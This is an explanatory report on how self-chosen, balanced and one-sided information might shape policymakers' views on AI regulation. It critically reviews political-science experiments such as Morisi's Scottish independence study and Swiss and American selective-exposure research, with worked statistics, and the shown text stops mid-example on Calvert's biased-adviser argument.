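# How the selection and balance of AI risk information shapes policymakers' positions on regulation

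## What do selection and balance mean, and how can their effects be measured?

Many governments are deciding whether and how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Their policymakers (legislators, ministers, local elected officials, their staff and agency officials) get much of what they know about the risks from reports, briefings and testimony by researchers, AI companies, campaign groups and civil servants. Much of this material argues for one side. Political scientists have long studied how such material changes opinions, but mostly among voters and mostly on subjects other than AI.

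Suppose a legislator has one evening to prepare for a decision on an AI safety bill, such as one requiring developers to test their most powerful systems for dangerous abilities before release. She can search for and read whatever she likes, read a file from the legislature's research service with four papers for the bill and four against, or take a briefing from a lobbyist who wants the bill to fail.

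Selection means deciding which of the available material reaches a policymaker. Balance means the mix of arguments for and against a proposal in the material she receives. Self-chosen information is what she picks from a menu or finds on her own. A balanced set, such as a file from a research service, is assigned by someone else and has equal numbers of arguments on each side. A one-sided briefing, such as one from a lobbyist, argues for only one position.

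Selection and balance can vary separately. A legislator who searches alone may read both sides equally, while an aide may give her a file that leans heavily one way. An experiment that compares self-chosen information with a balanced set therefore changes both who chooses the texts and how balanced they are. If the two groups end up with different views, the researcher cannot tell which change was responsible without further work, such as giving a third group the same texts the first group chose.

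### From the available arguments to a vote

The funding decisions of companies, universities and campaign groups limit which arguments about AI risk are produced, and only a small part of that material reaches a legislator. If she chooses it herself, she may prefer material that agrees with what she already thinks, a tendency called selective exposure. Her staff also select when they decide which emails to forward and which reports to summarise in a page. Lobbyists leave out whatever hurts their clients, and committees choose which witnesses to call.

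Next she weighs what she has read. She may rate arguments for her own side as stronger than equally good arguments against it, which researchers call the prior attitude effect. This weighing leads her to a position, meaning a stance that she states or puts on record. Voting is a later step, and she may never get to it, because a committee can keep the bill from reaching the floor. If the bill does reach the floor, she may follow a party cue, a signal of where her party stands, instead of the arguments.

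A trusted adviser can affect several of these steps at once. The *Cambridge Handbook of Experimental Political Science* (Druckman, Green and colleagues) describes an experiment that Redd published in 2002. Undergraduates played a leader facing an invasion and a hostage crisis, and could look up what four advisers thought of four options. Redd told some of them that the political adviser had given the best advice in the past. These participants used that adviser's view to decide what else to look up, and tended to avoid any option the adviser disliked, whatever its overall merit. Participants who believed the four advisers were equally good searched more widely and more often chose the best overall option. Students playing a role are a weak guide to how a real legislative office behaves, but the mechanism is easy to recognise.

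### Why comparing readers misleads

Comparing legislators who attended a briefing with those who stayed away can't reliably show whether the briefing changed minds, because the legislators chose whether to attend. Druckman and colleagues illustrate this problem with televised election debates. If most of the people who watch already support one candidate, watchers and non-watchers will hold different views afterwards even if the debate changed nobody's mind. Comparing only people of the same age or ideology helps only if those traits are what set the groups apart. The same problem arises with AI. In the survey study *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), people's awareness of existing rules depended mainly on their interest and their habit of seeking information. Legislators who have read a lot about AI risk were probably curious or worried about it before they began.

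Random assignment removes this problem. The researcher uses something like a coin flip to decide who gets the briefing (the treatment group) and who gets nothing or something neutral (the control group). Before the briefing, the two groups are alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured, so the control group's answers show how the treatment group would have answered without it. The difference between the groups' average answers estimates the average treatment effect, and a statistical test shows how easily chance alone could have produced a difference that large.

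Legislators are difficult to study in experiments because they ignore much of what people send them. Suppose a researcher emails a brief to 100 offices, 25 read it, and 100 control offices receive nothing. The difference in average outcomes between the two groups measures the effect of sending the brief. Dividing that difference by 0.25 gives the average effect on the offices that read it, provided that an unread brief has no effect and no control office obtained a copy. The experiment can't measure how the brief would affect offices that would never read it.

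Policymakers may also have heard the arguments already. In a chapter of the same handbook, the political scientists Brian Gaines and James Kuklinski give an invented example in which attack advertisements make people less likely to vote, but each advertisement has less effect than the one before. For people who have seen none and have a 70% chance of voting, one advertisement lowers that chance by 7 percentage points. For people who have already seen four, one more lowers it by less than 2. An experiment on heavily lobbied legislators could find almost no effect for the same reason, even if the earlier lobbying had worked.

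### Adding free choice to random assignment

Random assignment also gives the brief to people who would never have opened it. The researcher then learns what would happen if everyone read it, but may have wanted to know what happens when people choose what to read.

In an invented example, the same brief has very different effects under compulsory reading and free choice. Suppose 60% of a legislature would choose to read a brief that warns about AI risk, and the other 40% would read nothing on the subject. The brief would raise support for a bill by 2 points on a 100-point scale among the 60%, who mostly agree with the brief already, and by 10 points among the rest. If everyone has to read it, average support rises by 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 points. If legislators can choose, only the 60% read it, and average support rises by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points. The 5.2-point estimate is therefore right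 for a compulsory briefing but far too high for a report on a website, which legislators can ignore.

The gap between assignment and free choice can be small. If the brief instead moves its willing readers by 10 points and the others by 2, the average effect is 6.8 points under assignment and 6.0 under free choice. If the 40% read an opposing brief instead of nothing, its effect on them would add to the free-choice result and could cancel the 1.2 points in the original example. *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials* (Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule behind the 5.2 points under assignment, which is to average the effects among the people who would choose each option, weighted by how many would choose it.

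A researcher who wants the 2 and the 10 separately needs another group. Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection*, proposed keeping random assignment to treatment or control and adding some participants who choose for themselves. Call the average support in the group that must read the brief A, in the control group C, and in the free-choice group F, and let p be the share of free choosers who pick the brief. Then:

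- effect on people who would pick the brief = (F − C) / p
- effect on people who would not = (A − F) / (1 − p)

In the example, the group that could choose whether to read the brief averages 1.2 points higher than the control group. Only 60% of them read it, so the effect on those who did is 1.2 / 0.6 = 2 points. The group that had to read it averages 4 points higher than the group that could choose. That difference comes entirely from the 40% who would not have chosen to read it, so the effect on them is 4 / 0.4 = 10 points.

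*How does treatment self-selection affect inferences about political communication?* (Leeper, 2016) applied this method to a proposal that American electricity companies buy renewable energy. Some of the 879 participants were assigned a text for or against the proposal, while others chose one by its headline. On a scale from 0 to 1, reading the favourable text instead of the opposing one raised support by 0.08 on average. The estimated effect was 0.12 among people who would choose the favourable text and 0.01 among people who would choose the opposing one. The 0.01 estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so the difference between the groups is suggestive at best.

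Leeper also found that who would pick a given text depends partly on whether people expect to be affected. Among participants who read that the law was about to take effect and would change their bills, 88% picked the text that agreed with their earlier opinion, compared with 63% of those who read that it would probably not affect them. A legislator might likewise choose differently in the week of a vote than in a quiet month.

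Knox and colleagues point out that the formulas assume a text has the same effect whether a person chose it or had to read it. This assumption may not hold in a legislature, where a member could read a brief she asked for more charitably than the same brief from her party leader's office.

With three or more options the subtraction no longer works, because the people who choose freely are spread across several texts. In *Persuading the enemy*, De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019) dealt with this by first asking all 7,298 American participants whether they would choose an article from Fox News (conservative), MSNBC (liberal) or the Food Network. After some unrelated questions, they let a random half choose an article and randomly assigned one to each person in the other half. The Fox article opposed legalising marijuana, the MSNBC article supported it, and the two were otherwise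 nearly identical.

Among people who chose what to read, those who preferred and read Fox held opinions 0.16 more conservative, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those who preferred and read MSNBC. The articles' effects were much smaller than this gap in the half of the experiment that assigned them at random. Reading Fox instead of MSNBC moved people who preferred Fox by 0.035, people who preferred entertainment by about 0.04, and people who preferred MSNBC by 0.018, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Most of the gap reflected who the readers were, so comparing the two readerships could overstate the articles' effect. The articles still mattered, since the researchers estimated that the gap would have shrunk to 0.10 if each side had read the other's article.

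These estimates rely on people's predictions of what they would choose, but between 16% and 19% of those given a free choice picked something else. Without any assumptions about how these people respond, none of the effects can be distinguished from zero. The results hold only if this mismatch makes no more than a modest difference. Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues add web-browsing records in *Media Measurement Matters* because stated preferences may differ from what people actually read.

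*When Audiences Can Tune Out* (Srinivasan, 2025) shows that the alternative offered also affects the results. A more attractive alternative draws more people away from the treatment, which changes who is left in each group and can even reverse the conclusion. Legislators who prefer a warning brief to an industry brief are a different group from those who prefer it to a free evening. Srinivasan instead measures how willing participants are to view the material by asking for the smallest payment they would accept to do so. In a test with advertisements about gun control, one favouring gun control had little effect on average but made the issue a higher priority for the people most willing to watch.

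### Which outcomes reveal a position

Support on a survey scale is only one outcome a researcher could record for a policymaker. Outcomes can be compared by their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the claim is that a brief has moved a legislator towards a bill. If 30% of the legislators it moved would click on a link in it, and so would 25% of those it did not move, a click has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and is very weak evidence. The table lists outcomes in order, from those that usually provide the weakest evidence to those that usually provide the strongest.

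| Outcome | Example | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | She clicks a link or attends a webinar | Opponents and the merely curious do so too |
| Belief | She now thinks a serious AI accident more likely | She may still think the bill would not help |
| Survey answer | She tells a researcher that she supports the bill | The answer costs her nothing, and she may want to please |
| Public signature | She signs an open letter for regulation | The letter may commit her to no particular text |
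| Sponsorship | She puts her name to the bill | She may expect it to die in committee |
| Vote | She votes for the bill | Party discipline or a bargain may explain it |

Engagement and position can move in opposite directions. In Leeper's experiment, the favourable text raised support for the energy proposal but reduced the share of people who asked for more information by email by 13 percentage points. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues found that people who preferred MSNBC were less willing to share or discuss the Fox article than the MSNBC one, although their opinions barely differed after reading either.

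Votes are at the bottom of the table because they make law, but they are an insensitive measure of the effects of information. A briefing could change a legislator's mind even if she still votes with her party. A finding that a briefing changed votes is therefore strong evidence that it had an effect. If an experiment finds no change, the briefing may still have altered beliefs, or there may have been too few legislators to detect an effect.

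### What researchers have tested

Whether a result applies to another case depends on how similar the people, setting, material and outcome are. Choice-and-assignment experiments have so far mostly shown ordinary American adults one-sided texts or advertisements, on topics such as marijuana, energy and guns, and recorded their survey answers. Morisi (2014), in *Shaping voting intentions*, compared self-chosen with balanced arguments about Scottish independence, but among people in Edinburgh, most of them students. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI and recorded engagement. No published experiment appears to have randomised policymakers between self-chosen and balanced information about AI and then measured their positions.

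## What happened when Scottish voters chose their arguments or were given a balanced set?

The closest guide to how policymakers might respond is an experiment on Scottish independence, which people living in Scotland would vote on in September 2014. Most polls that year showed No ahead. In late April and early May, Davide Morisi and Céline Colombo, doctoral researchers at the European University Institute in Florence, brought 296 eligible voters into a computer lab at the University of Edinburgh for sessions of about 45 minutes.

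Morisi analysed three groups, 176 people in all. The group that chose its own texts saw 16 headlines in random order, eight for independence and eight against. They clicked on one headline at a time and read the text behind it, until they had read eight. Everyone in the balanced group read the same eight texts, four on each side. Both groups then said how they would vote if the referendum were the next day. The control group answered that question first and picked their eight texts afterwards.

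Each text was about 200 words long. The researchers took the arguments from newspapers, campaign websites, policy papers and academic reports, tested them beforehand and dropped the weakest. One text for independence described Scotland's oil reserves and its potential for wind and tidal power. According to one text against it, even a 1% fall in exports to the rest of the UK would cost £450 million in sales. The researchers removed every mention of a source, party or politician so that readers could not rely on party cues.

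Morisi asked the two reading groups which side they favoured only after they had read the arguments. Asking them beforehand as well would have been simpler, but people who have just stated an intention may stick to it. Before the reading, he asked only how certain they were, how likely they were to vote and how much they cared, so he didn't know which side each group favoured at the start.

About 94% of the participants were students, half came from outside the UK, and a quarter had moved to Scotland since the start of 2013, so they were not typical Scottish voters. About 40% had not decided how to vote, and another 30% said they might change their minds.

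### The results

| Group | People | Yes | No | Undecided or would not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (answered before reading) | 59 | 18.6% | 54.2% | 27.1% |
| Self-chosen texts | 58 | 29.3% | 56.9% | 13.7% |
| Balanced set | 59 | 33.9% | 45.8% | 20.4% |

Eleven people in the control group intended to vote Yes, compared with 17 of those who chose their texts and 20 of those who read the balanced set. Morisi concluded in 2014 that the balanced set did more to raise support for independence, and that free choice did more to end indecision.

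Both conclusions depend on small gaps between small groups. A standard error measures how much a gap would typically vary by chance if the researcher repeated the experiment with new people. For two percentages it is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂, where p is the share giving an answer in each group and n is the number of people in it. For the Yes shares in the balanced and self-chosen groups, the calculation is:

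√(0.339 × 0.661 / 59 + 0.293 × 0.707 / 58) = 0.086, or 8.6 percentage points

The gap between these groups was 4.6 points, about half its standard error. The next table shows the same calculation for the other main results. The 95% range is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if reading or choosing made no difference.

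| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error | 95% range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes: balanced minus self-chosen | +4.6 | 8.6 | −12 to +21 | 0.59 |
| Yes: balanced minus control | +15.3 | 8.0 | −0.3 to +31 | 0.06 |
| Yes: self-chosen minus control | +10.7 | 7.8 | −5 to +26 | 0.17 |
| Undecided: self-chosen minus control | −13.4 | 7.3 | −28 to +1 | 0.07 |

The experiment was too small to show whether self-chosen or balanced information had the larger effect. The true difference in Yes votes could favour either by more than 10 percentage points. If the balanced set really does produce 4.6 points more support, Morisi would have needed about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 58 or 59 in each, he had that chance only if the difference was at least about 24 points. The evidence that free choice reduces indecision more than a balanced set does is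 also weak, since the difference was 6.7 points with a standard error of 6.9.

The comparisons with the control group are stronger, but none has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. Morisi reported two as significant at the 5% level because he used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in one direction and so halve the p-value. A one-tailed test is reasonable if the researcher has predicted the direction in advance. Morisi had predicted that reading would raise support for independence among politically active people, but he had not predicted an overall rise.

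In *Voting under uncertainty* (2016), the journal version, Morisi concluded instead that reading raised support for independence whether or not people could choose their texts. Combining the two reading groups gives a better test of this claim. Of their 117 members, 37 (31.6%) intended to vote Yes, which is 13 percentage points more than in the control group, with a p-value of about 0.05. This is moderate evidence that reading the arguments increased support for independence among these participants.

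The balanced group's 4.6-point lead over the self-chosen group may be partly due to its larger share of risk-takers. Morisi asked people how much they liked taking risks and split them at the median. The balanced group had 43 risk-takers out of 59, compared with 32 out of 59 in the control group and 32 out of 58 in the self-chosen group. In the control group, 28% of risk-takers intended to vote Yes, compared with 7% of the more cautious. If the balanced group had contained the same mix of risk-takers as the control group, its Yes share would have been 31.6% instead of 33.9%, and its lead over the self-chosen group would have fallen by half, to about 2 points.

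### What people chose to read

Most people who could choose their texts picked a balanced set. Of the 117 people in the control and self-chosen groups, 61% read four texts on each side. Most of the others read five on one side and three on the other, and only nine people went as far as six and two. Choosing headlines at random would produce an even split only 38% of the time, so chance alone doesn't explain the balance. The layout may have encouraged it. Twelve of the 16 texts came in pairs on the same subject, such as whether universities would do better inside or outside the UK, and people who had read one text in a pair might have wanted to read the reply.

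The two groups therefore read much the same mix of arguments, so the experiment mainly tested whether it matters who picks the texts. It can't show how reading only their own side would have affected people, because almost nobody did that. The individual texts also differed between the groups. Everyone in the balanced group read the same eight, and if these included the best arguments for independence, that alone would have raised the group's Yes share.

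Selective exposure was weak overall and mostly limited to people who had definitely decided how to vote. Of the 25 who were firmly for No, 44% read mostly arguments against independence, 32% read four on each side, and 24% read mostly arguments for independence. Only seven people were firmly for Yes, and three of them read mostly their own side. Of the 16 who still had no preference when asked how they would vote, 88% read a balanced set.

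### How people judged the arguments

The prior attitude effect was much clearer. After each text, participants rated the strength of its argument from 0 to 10, with instructions to do so whether or not they agreed with it. People who intended to vote Yes still gave arguments for independence an average of 7.1 and arguments against it 4.7. People who intended to vote No gave arguments for independence 5.4 and arguments against it 7.1. The same pattern appeared in the balanced group, where everyone read the same texts.

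Undecided people rated the two sides almost equally, at 5.97 for independence and 6.12 against. This suggests that the texts were about equally strong, and that the gaps in other groups' ratings came from the readers. The gap was largest among people firmly for Yes, who gave their own side 7.8 and the other side 3.3. It generally shrank as certainty fell, although people who only leaned towards No still favoured their own side by 2 points.

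People in the two reading groups rated the texts before stating a voting intention, so some may have chosen a side because its arguments impressed them. Morisi accepts that the ratings and voting intentions probably influenced each other. The control group gives better evidence that people favour arguments for the side they already support, because its members stated an intention before seeing any of the texts and also rated their own side's arguments higher.

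Readers may therefore still weigh a balanced set unevenly. In *Hearing the Other Side*, Colombo (2017) used the experiment to test two remedies. Prompting people to consider the opposite view had no significant effect. People who expected to have to justify their opinion to strangers did more to recognise and connect different perspectives. In her thesis, *Partisan, not Ignorant* (2016), Colombo concluded that citizens need both diverse, balanced information and a reason to try to be accurate, such as having to defend their views to people who disagree.

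### Who seemed to move

Morisi expected reading arguments to affect undecided voters most, and it appeared to do so in the group that chose its own arguments. Compared with similar people in the control group, the Yes share was 17 points higher among those who had made no decision, 8 points higher among those who might change their minds and 2 points higher among those who had definitely decided.

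The balanced group doesn't fit this pattern, with corresponding gaps of 16, 14 and 14 points. The last gap is odd because the people it covers had said just before reading that they would not change their minds. The texts may have moved a few of them anyway. But chance may also have put more committed Yes voters in the balanced group, which would inflate its overall result. Morisi couldn't check this because he had not asked which side they were on. The 14-point gap comes from seven Yes voters out of 20 instead of four out of 19, which could easily happen by chance.

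The results by party are the best hint that choosing texts and being assigned them have different effects. Among people close to a party that opposed independence, 68% of the control group intended to vote No, compared with 84% of those who chose their texts and 58% of those who read the balanced set. Free choice may have strengthened these people's existing view while the balanced set weakened it, as theories of selective exposure predict. The gap between 84% and 58% would be significant at the 5% level in a two-tailed test if Morisi had made no other comparisons.

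However, he divided the participants in 11 ways, including by interest in politics, national identity and years spent in Scotland, which produced 24 subgroups and 96 comparisons of a Yes or No share with the control group. He marked a rise or fall as significant whenever its one-tailed p-value was below 0.1. Chance alone would produce such a result in about one comparison in five, or 19 of the 96, and he marked 33. Reading therefore probably did have some effect, but few of the individual subgroup results are reliable. The excess over 19 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparisons reuse the same 176 people and one chance difference can show up in several of them.

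The results differed most by country of birth. Among participants born in the UK, only one of the 27 in the control group intended to vote Yes, compared with nine of the 32 who chose their texts and 13 of the 32 who read the balanced set. Among those born elsewhere, the Yes share did not rise. This is consistent with Morisi's prediction that the arguments would win more Yes votes from people with a stronger emotional stake in the question. The control group may also have happened to contain unusually few UK-born Yes voters.

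### Why would balanced arguments help one side?

Morisi argues that reading equal numbers of equally strong arguments can still help Yes more than No, because it reduces voters' uncertainty about independence. Voters knew roughly what staying in the UK would be like, but they were less sure what independence would bring, and cautious people mark down an option when its outcome is uncertain. In an article written just before the vote, Morisi said that information made independence less of a "leap of faith".

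Suppose a voter rates staying in the UK at 5 out of 10. She thinks independence would probably be slightly better, at 6, but takes off 2 points because she is so unsure, leaving 4. She then reads four good arguments on each side. They cancel out, so her best guess stays at 6, but she now has a clearer idea of what could happen and takes off only half a point. Independence now scores 5.5, so she switches to Yes.

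On this account, cautious people should respond most because they discount uncertain options the most, and Morisi found roughly that. Compared with the control group, the Yes share among people who disliked risk was 23 points higher for those who chose their texts and 18 points higher for those who read the balanced set. Among risk-takers, the differences were 0 and 9 points, respectively.

Morisi also argues that people who expected their household finances to improve had more to lose from the uncertainty of independence. Reading seemed to win Yes votes only among people who didn't expect an improvement. In that subgroup, the Yes share was about 28 percentage points higher in both reading groups than in the control group. This result is flawed because the control group answered the question about their finances before reading anything, while the other two groups answered it after reading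 about the economics of independence. In the control group, 59% expected to be better off, compared with 42% of those who chose their texts and 51% of those who read the balanced set. If the texts made some people more pessimistic about their finances, the subgroups are no longer comparable.

Other details fit Morisi's explanation less well. His 2014 paper includes no measure of how risky people thought independence was before or after reading, so the central step in the explanation is untested. At least one of the texts against independence stressed uncertainty over Scotland's currency and EU membership, which ought to have made cautious readers more nervous. Although Morisi wrote in 2016 that Yes gained mainly because fewer people were undecided, more than half of the difference in the balanced group came from a smaller No share.

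A simpler explanation may be that reading both sides pulls people towards an even split. In the control group No led Yes by 54% to 19%, so a pull towards the middle would have helped Yes whichever option seemed riskier. A later experiment fits this explanation at least as well. Morisi's *Risk-takers and referendums* describes an online study, run in June 2016 with 259 participants, of a balanced set of arguments about whether the UK should leave the European Union. Reading the arguments raised support for leaving among cautious people, as his account predicts, and slightly reduced it among risk-takers, who generally leaned more towards leaving. Morisi suggests that the arguments alerted risk-takers to dangers they had ignored. But both shifts brought the two groups closer together, as a pull towards the middle would also do.

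Research on Colombia's 2016 referendum on a peace deal with the FARC rebels gives his account more support. In *Risks and Opportunities of Direct Democracy*, Masullo and Morisi (2019) tested arguments about risks and opportunities separately. They reasoned that if people mainly fear losses, warnings about what would happen without a deal should work best. If people are mainly put off by uncertainty, arguments about opportunities should work better, because they directly reduce uncertainty about the new option, whereas warnings only criticise the alternative. Only arguments about the deal's opportunities raised support for it. The participants were volunteers, not a representative sample, and the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of reading both sides together.

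If Morisi is right, a balanced set of arguments pushes readers towards whichever option they find more uncertain. With an AI bill, that option might be the new rules for some legislators, and letting companies carry on without them for others.

### The follow-up survey and the headlines

The journal version added a follow-up survey of the participants, and Morisi also cited the growth of the Yes vote during the real campaign as support for his conclusion. Neither adds much evidence that reading caused the shift. The control group had also read eight texts by the end of the laboratory session, so the follow-up survey could not compare readers with people who had read nothing. In 66 opinion polls that Morisi collected from the campaign, Yes gained as the number of undecided voters fell, while No stayed about level, but many other events in Scotland during those months could have moved the polls.

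No won the referendum by 55% to 45%. Research Live's *Behavioural science predicted a No vote says Cialdini* reported that the psychologist Robert Cialdini had expected undecided voters to decide the result in No's favour because people are reluctant to change. The result doesn't settle the disagreement between him and Morisi, since No had been ahead for most of the campaign and could have won even if most undecided voters had chosen Yes.

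The study reached the newspapers ten days before the referendum through a University of Edinburgh press release, *Yes vote chances rise with access to more information, study says* (2014). The university stated that a balanced set of arguments had raised support for independence among undecided voters by 10 to 15 per cent. In Morisi's paper, those figures are percentage points and cover all participants, including those who had firmly decided. The 10-point figure comes from the group that chose its own texts. Among undecided participants, the Yes share was 16 to 17 points higher in both reading groups than in the control group, but each reading group had fewer than 30 undecided people and the control group had 26.

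The release also stated that 70% of participants had been undecided or open to changing their minds, and that indecision had halved by the end. These claims used different measures, so readers could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the 70% fell to 35%. The second referred to the share who were undecided or would not vote, which was 27% in the control group and 14% in the group that chose its texts. In the balanced group, this share was only a quarter lower than in the control group.

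Supporters of independence welcomed the findings. The Herald quoted Blair Jenkins, the chief executive of the Yes campaign, as saying the research supported his side's view. The headline in City A.M. read "the more you know, the more likely you are to vote yes". Morisi had not tested that claim, because everyone in the two reading groups read the same number of texts, eight.

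## Do people who can choose pick only their own side, and is that a mistake?

In Edinburgh, 61% of the people who could choose their texts read four on each side. An older and better-known experiment with a similar layout found the opposite. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge showed American students a screen listing 16 arguments about gun control or affirmative action and let them open eight. Before opening an argument, the students could see which organisation it came from, such as the National Rifle Association, but not what it said. They tended to open arguments from organisations on their own side, and this tendency was strongest among those who knew the most about politics.

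Source labels may explain much of the difference. Morisi had removed every source's name, so his participants chose from headlines alone. *Red Media, Blue Media* (Iyengar and Hahn, 2009) found in an experiment that Republicans and conservatives preferred news reports attributed to Fox News and avoided those attributed to CNN and the public broadcaster NPR. Another possible reason is that most Americans have a settled view on guns, whereas about 40% of the Edinburgh participants had not decided how to vote.

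### Swiss voters before and during a campaign

Most studies of selective exposure don't offer a single source covering both sides, though many readers would want one. Zumofen, Stadelmann-Steffen and Bühlmann (2023), in *No, It Is Not All About Selective Exposure*, included such a source in two online surveys before Switzerland's May 2017 referendum on a new Energy Act, which dealt with renewable power and replacing nuclear energy.

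In March, before the campaign began, participants chose one of four sources: a summary of the arguments for the act, one of the arguments against it, a comparison of the two, or a summary of their preferred party's arguments. In April, during the campaign, a different group chose four sources from twelve. Of the twelve, three supported the act, three opposed it, four were balanced, one came from the participant's preferred party and one came from the government.

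The researchers called a choice "enlightened" if the source was balanced, came from the government or contradicted the participant's own view. For undecided people, only balanced and government sources counted. The last two rows of the table show what share of choices would be enlightened if people picked at random.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,245 | 735 |
| "Enlightened" choices | 65.1% | 54.9% |
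| Random choice, person with a view | 50% | 67% |
| Random choice, undecided person | 25% | 42% |

The March result is good evidence that people wanted to hear both sides. About two-thirds of the electorate was undecided at that point, and if a group with that mix picked at random, only 33% of its choices would be "enlightened". The April result, 54.9%, may instead show mild selective exposure. Participants counted as undecided only if they answered exactly 50 when asked how they would vote on a scale from 0 to 100, so most probably counted as having a view. If so, random picking would have produced more than 54.9%. The paper does not make clear whether its percentages already correct for the number of options.

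Zumofen and colleagues also measured how strongly people felt, using four questions about matters such as energy prices and imports. Scores ran from 0, for answers that cancelled out, to 6, for answers that all pointed firmly the same way. Each extra point multiplied the odds of an "enlightened" choice by 1.07 in March, before the campaign, and by 0.86 in April, in the middle of it. Compared with a score of 0, a score of 6 therefore meant odds about 50% higher in March and about 60% lower in April.

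The rise in March wasn't steady, however. People with moderately strong views made an "enlightened" choice about 67% of the time, compared with less than 60% for those at both ends of the scale. The researchers suggest that people with stronger views also tend to be better educated and more interested in politics, and so get more out of hearing both sides. That can't be the whole explanation, because their analysis already adjusted for education, knowledge and interest.

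The researchers suggest an explanation for the April result: people who have made up their minds find opposing arguments uncomfortable. This is plausible, but neither survey measured discomfort. It is also hard to attribute the change to the campaign, because the surveys differed. The April participants had more sources to choose from, and the researchers asked them to pick sources they would use to advise a friend. Earlier research had found that people choose more evenly when advising someone else, so this instruction probably hid some selective exposure.

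Stronger party attachment multiplied the odds of choosing a party's or a like-minded source by 2.25 in March and 1.87 in April. Most legislators belong to a party and many have strong views, so they may choose less evenly than the average Swiss voter. On a new subject such as AI, they might still read widely at first and narrow their reading once their party has taken a side.

### What politicians look for

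Experiments on politicians' own searches mostly concern local officials learning from other places. Butler, De Vries and Solaz (2019), in *Studying policy diffusion at the individual level*, found that European local officials did not prefer to learn about policies that local governments in their own country had tried. The officials were also no less interested in policies that the European Union had endorsed. This is evidence against national bias, but officials without that bias could still avoid arguments against their own positions.

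A closer test, *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (Butler, Volden and colleagues, 2017), found some avoidance among American municipal officials. The researchers described other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures to the officials and offered them the chance to learn more. Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less willing to accept. Stressing that the policy had worked, or that officials of their own party had adopted it elsewhere, could overcome this reluctance.

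Reading the same material may not make officials agree. *How Does Partisanship Influence Policy Diffusion?* (2018) reports two experiments in which local officials were more likely to consider a policy when members of their own party endorsed it. Extra information about the policy did not reduce this bias. The officials' searches suggested that the bias didn't come from reading different things or paying less attention to the policy's drawbacks, but this part of the analysis was exploratory and not planned in advance as a test.

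Some politicians may hardly search for information. *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* (2026), a registered trial with 3,521 local politicians, identified two obstacles: politicians know too little about how to judge and apply evidence, and they have weak political incentives to use it. Without a one-sided briefing, such a politician may get no information.

### Does asking for information change its effect?

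A legislator who requests a brief may also use it differently from one who receives the same brief unasked. Voessing and Weber (2017) tested this idea in a laboratory with 342 German participants around the time of the 2014 European Parliament elections. Participants read a text about whether the EU or national governments should take charge of employment policy, and which parties supported each option. The researchers randomly assigned these positions to four real parties, which was believable because few voters knew where the parties stood.

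Afterwards, participants rated on an 11-point scale how likely they were ever to vote for each party. If a reader who wanted more decisions made in Brussels gave higher ratings to the parties described in the text as sharing her view, she had used the information. The experiment therefore measured whether people applied what they read to their choice of party, not whether it changed their opinion of the policy.

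Some participants had to read the text, and others could choose whether to read it. Comparing only these two groups would mix the effect of choosing with differences between curious and incurious people, so the researchers added a third group, whose members believed they were selecting what to read but all received the same text. The researchers also wrote a better, longer version of the text and a poorer, shorter one.

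The table shows how much higher participants rated a party that fully agreed with them than one that fully disagreed. Standard errors are in brackets, and the middle column adjusts for the kind of person who chose to read.

| Text | Had to read it | Chose to read it | Believed they had chosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 0.59 (0.47) | 0.62 (0.58) | 0.59 (0.71) |
| Better | −0.41 (0.72) | 1.42 (0.70) | 1.59 (0.48) |

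With the better text, the gap between people who believed they had chosen it and people who had to read it was 2.0 points (standard error about 0.87, p about 0.02, if the two estimates are independent). The corresponding gap for people who really chose was 1.8 points (p about 0.07), but it depends on the adjustment, without which the estimate of 1.42 falls to 0.91, too small to distinguish from zero.

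These results are suggestive, but the experiment divided a small sample into many groups. Across both versions of the text, Voessing and Weber found no significant advantage for people who sought the information. Oddly, the better text did worse than the poorer one among people who had to read it, and chance is the most likely reason.

If willing readers respond more to a text when they choose it than when they are made to read it, the formulas that Gaines and Kuklinski proposed would understate the text's effect on unwilling readers. A trial that emails unrequested briefs to legislators could likewise understate the effect of the same briefs on legislators who ask for them.

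### Why a biased adviser can be worth more than a neutral one

In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that someone who cares only about making the right decision should sometimes choose like-minded sources, though many people regard doing so as a failure of reasoning. His argument rests on the fact that advice is imperfect and has value only if it could change what the listener does. It holds even if biased advice is no cheaper or more pleasant to hear.

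Suppose a legislator thinks it 30% likely that a rule on AI testing is necessary, and will back it only if that probability rises above 50%. She has no time to read the evidence, so she asks an adviser for a yes or no. A neutral adviser says yes if the evidence is strong or moderate. A sceptic reads the same evidence but says yes only if it is strong. The evidence in this invented example turns out as follows.

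| Evidence for the rule | If the rule is necessary | If it is unnecessary | Neutral adviser | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30% | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Moderate | 35% | 25% | Yes | No |
| Weak | 25% | 35% | No | No |
| Very weak | 10% | 30% | No | No |

The neutral adviser therefore says yes 65% of the time when the rule is necessary and 35% of the time when it isn't. For the sceptic, the figures are 30% and 10%. After a yes, the legislator's belief that the rule is necessary becomes:

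- neutral adviser: (0.30 × 0.65) / (0.30 × 0.65 + 0.70 × 0.35) = 0.195 / 0.440 = 44%
- sceptic: (0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.09 / 0.16 = 56%

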